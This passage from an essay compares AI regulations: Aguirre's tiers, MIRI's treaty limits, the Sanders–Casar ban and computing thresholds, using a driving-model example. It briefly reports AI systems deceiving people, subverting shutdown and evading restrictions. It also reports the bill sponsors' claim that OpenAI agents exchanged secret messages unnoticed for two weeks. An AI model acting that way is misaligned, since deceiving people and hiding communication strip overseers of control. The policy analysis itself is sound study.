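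He would regulate systems below those caps according to how many of his three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) they have to a high degree. Several tiers would require a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptably low.

| Tier | Systems | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | None |
| 1 | Strong in one | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
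| 2 | Strong in two | Registration, a safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval before training, and a much stricter safety case before use |
| 4 | Above either computing cap | Prohibited until countries agree to raise the cap |

He would also make developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable for harm, so a victim wouldn't have to prove negligence. Liability would be joint and several, so the victim could recover the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. Developers of systems that are clearly narrow, weak or passive would be exempt from these stricter rules.

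This exemption would give companies a financial reason to keep a product narrow, which competition often doesn't provide. It would work only if courts could tell whether a product was narrow, and a company facing a large claim would have a strong reason to argue that its product was.

### A treaty draft that mentions cars

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had a different name when Karnofsky criticised it in 2012, proposes much lower limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty that would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. It defines superintelligence as AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

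The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of an existing model above 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would be legal but monitored. These limits would apply whatever the model is for, so they would stop a very large weather model as well as a chatbot. An international body could make exceptions for fields it considered safe, and the draft gives self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples.

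MIRI's default is therefore the reverse of the EU's. In the EU, a large model is exempt from the general-purpose rules if it does only one job. Under the treaty, a large model would be illegal until its developer persuaded the international body to make an exception. The treaty is safer if officials are likely to mistake general models for narrow ones, but it would delay useful narrow systems while their developers waited for permission.

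### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a US bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban some AI systems and pause work on others. A UK bill would also ban superintelligent AI (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*).

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of banned AI systems in September. Their first summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied the ban to any system that matches or exceeds human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that "can easily be modified" to do so. The strongest chatbots of 2026 might already be illegal under that wording. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the version introduced on September 23 as covering systems that beat human performance in most domains or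 tasks. "Most" is a higher standard than "a broad range", but applying it requires a list of tasks, and researchers disagree about what belongs on it.

The definition also includes any system that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* criticises such definitions because a regulator has to act before the harm occurs. It recommends banning concrete precursors, as nuclear treaties do, with thresholds that leave little room for argument.

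The bill does contain a list of precursors. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six traits that could lead to superintelligence. Five of them are the ability to:

- automate AI research or greatly accelerate it
- get around restrictions and hack into computers
- help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions.

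*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, also lists subverting shutdown commands among the abilities the ban would cover.

None of these traits requires a system to be general. The drug-discovery software that proposed chemical weapons had one of them, and Cicero, the program that misled other players at Diplomacy, arguably did too. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar told reporters the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. But a company whose narrow model designs medicines could have to show that it doesn't also help design poisons.

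The pause is separate from the ban and depends only on the amount of computing used to train a system. It would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell such systems, and federal approval before releasing one. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

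### Objections to the ban

Del Schlangen argued in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026 that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. When its sponsors announced the bill, they said that current models can hack into computers and automate research, and both abilities are on the list of precursors. Schlangen also objects that the bill punishes developers for what a system could do, even if it has harmed nobody, and that the criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as intent.

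Schlangen is probably right about current models. The evaluation group METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with the research. A prosecutor could reasonably call that great acceleration. But the sponsors may not see this as a flaw in the bill, since Casar wants Congress to "immediately ban AI systems too powerful to control". In reply to companies that prefer voluntary commitments, he said no other industry works that way.

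Vagueness is a more serious objection than the punishment of potential harm, since governments already restrict explosives and dangerous viruses before anyone misuses them. A researcher facing 20 years in prison needs to know in advance what "greatly accelerate" means.

The think tank ITIF (2026) objects to restricting general AI because more capable AI could speed up medicine and science and make life cheaper. Someone who favours narrow AI can answer that AlphaFold was a great advance in biology even though it could do nothing outside it. But a restriction would still give up some benefits, since general models now also design proteins and prove theorems.

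Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Casar has meanwhile taken up a simpler slogan, "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). Such a ban would depend on whether a system has that one ability rather than on how broad its abilities are, and no robotaxi would come close to having it.

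### One driving model under every test

Suppose a company fine-tunes a general vision-language model on driving, then distils it into a small model for its cars. The small model starts from random weights and outputs only a path, but the fine-tuned model can still write text.

A common estimate of the operations needed for training is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where N is the number of adjustable values and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Running a finished model takes only about 2 × N operations per token, because nothing has to adjust its values.

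| Step | Adjustable values | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the general model | 200 billion | 20 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Fine-tuning it into the driving teacher | 200 billion | 1 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Running the teacher to produce examples | 200 billion | 5 trillion | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| Training the onboard model on them | 2 billion | 5 trillion | 6 × 10²² |

The sizes are invented but plausible. The next table applies each test to the three models.

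| Test | General model | Driving teacher | Onboard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | Yes, with presumed systemic risk | Probably, while it can write text | No |
| California: foundation model | Yes, but too small to be "frontier" | Probably not, since it is designed for driving | No |
| Aguirre: tiers | Tier 2, or tier 3 if it acts alone | Tier 2 (general and capable) | Tier 2 (autonomous and capable) |
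| MIRI: treaty limits | Prohibited | Prohibited without an exception | Legal but monitored |
| Sanders–Casar: pause | Yes | Yes, if the general model's training counts | No |
| Sanders–Casar: precursor traits | Yes, if it has one | Yes, if it still has one | Almost certainly not |

Only Aguirre's tiers and MIRI's monitoring cover the onboard model. Aguirre's scheme puts the car in its tier because it acts by itself in traffic, and puts its teacher in the same tier because the teacher knows about many subjects. Grouping them this way seems sensible if the aim is to prevent harm in general, but it doesn't separate narrow systems from general ones.

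The EU's test and the American pause can cover the teacher without covering the car. Even if the teacher is covered, the driving company might have few duties under EU law. The guidelines treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the original training computation. The driving company's modification takes 5%, so the main duties stay with whoever made the general model. The teacher also never leaves the data centre, so lawyers could dispute whether the company has put it on the market.

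California's definition of a foundation model covers neither the teacher model nor the car. The teacher meets the criteria for training data and adaptability, but it falls outside the definition because the company designed it to drive. If the company offered the same model as a chatbot that didn't drive, it would probably count as a foundation model.

Whether the car's model is over the limit also depends on which operations are counted. Its own training took 6 × 10²² operations, but the teacher used another 2 × 10²⁴ to produce the training examples. Under the AI Act's introductory text, operations used to make synthetic data count towards a model's total. If MIRI's treaty worked the same way, the onboard model would exceed the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ and be illegal without an exception. If officials also counted the general model's training, every model distilled from it, even one small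 enough to run in a doorbell, would exceed 10²⁵.

### Computing as a stand-in for generality

Lawmakers like computing thresholds because developers know roughly how much computing they have used and can tell before training whether a rule will apply. But a developer can use an enormous amount of computing to train a system for one task. Epoch AI estimates that AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program from 2017 that could only play Go, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. GPT-3 took about the same. Only the EU's condition about language separates the two, because its first condition is based on computing.

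A general model can also fall below a threshold. Llama-3.2-1B, the small Meta model that Michaud and colleagues pruned, learned from up to 9 trillion tokens of text. By the formula above, its own training took about 7 × 10²² operations, which is less than the EU's threshold of 10²³. It can discuss nearly every subject, though it isn't very good at most of them.

Thresholds also become outdated as training methods improve. Epoch AI estimated that between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to train a language model of a given quality halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 5.5 × 10²² in five years. A threshold set to cover the strongest models of one year would miss equally capable models a few years later, unless someone lowered it.

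LawAI, a legal research institute, defended computing thresholds in its comments on a California report about frontier models, though it agreed that lawmakers will need to update them. It argued that a speed limit of 65 miles per hour is no less arbitrary than one of 66, but governments still set speed limits. This is a good defence of drawing a line somewhere on a scale, but a computing threshold is less direct than a speed limit because computing is an imperfect proxy for generality.

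The comparison with the Go program suggests that the amount of computing used to train a model is most useful as a first filter. It can spare thousands of small companies from having to prove anything, and officials can then look at what the remaining models do. The EU's guidelines work roughly like this.

### Changes after a model is approved

The company in the example could also turn its driving teacher back into a general assistant. If the teacher still had most of its old knowledge, 300 million tokens of fine-tuning might be enough. That would take about 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.0015% of the computation used to train the general model, which is far below the EU's one-third threshold and MIRI's limit on further training. Connecting the car to a separate chatbot would take no training.

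The sponsors' phrase "can easily be modified" covers this problem better than any operation count, but they didn't define "easily". A law could define it precisely with retraining tests like those Glarou and Jaggi ran on filtered models. A model sold as narrow would have to remain poor at other subjects after a fixed amount of fine-tuning. The driving teacher would probably fail, whereas an onboard model that began with random values should pass.

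The required amount would have to be fairly high, since even Glarou and Jaggi's best-protected model recovered with very little text. That would be hard on developers who publish models for anyone to download, because they can't prevent further training. A company that keeps its model on its own computers or locked inside a car could reasonably argue for a lower amount.

### Who would inspect the models?

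Inspectors can check computing power without understanding the models that use it. MIRI's draft treaty relies on tracking AI chips and would cover any cluster with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their full speed take about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and five years to reach 10²⁴. A cluster below the size limit therefore couldn't break the treaty's main prohibition in any reasonable time.

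But chips do the same kind of arithmetic for a driving model as for a chatbot. If the international body exempted self-driving vehicles, a company could claim that a large training run was for a driving model and train something else. To enforce the exemption, inspectors would have to examine the training data and test the finished model, and so make the difficult judgement that a computing limit was supposed to avoid. Countries would also have to let foreign inspectors in. Representative Ro Khanna has called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards, Roll Call reports.

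The Sanders–Casar bill would have the new department monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. The sponsors argue that outside monitoring is needed because companies miss things. Their announcement says that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got access to the internet and exchanged secret messages, and that the company took nearly two weeks to discover this. Supervising removal would be difficult, because an inspector who only asked the model questions would miss skills that a little fine-tuning could bring back.

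Onboard driving models would get little attention from any of these inspectors. If such a model learned English unusually fast, that would reveal hidden general knowledge, but neither the EU's rules nor SB 53 requires companies to test for this. Road safety agencies can demand information about the cars, but they have no reason to run a language test. The AI Office in Brussels has a reason to care about general models, but a network that outputs only a path falls outside the definition that gives the office its powers.
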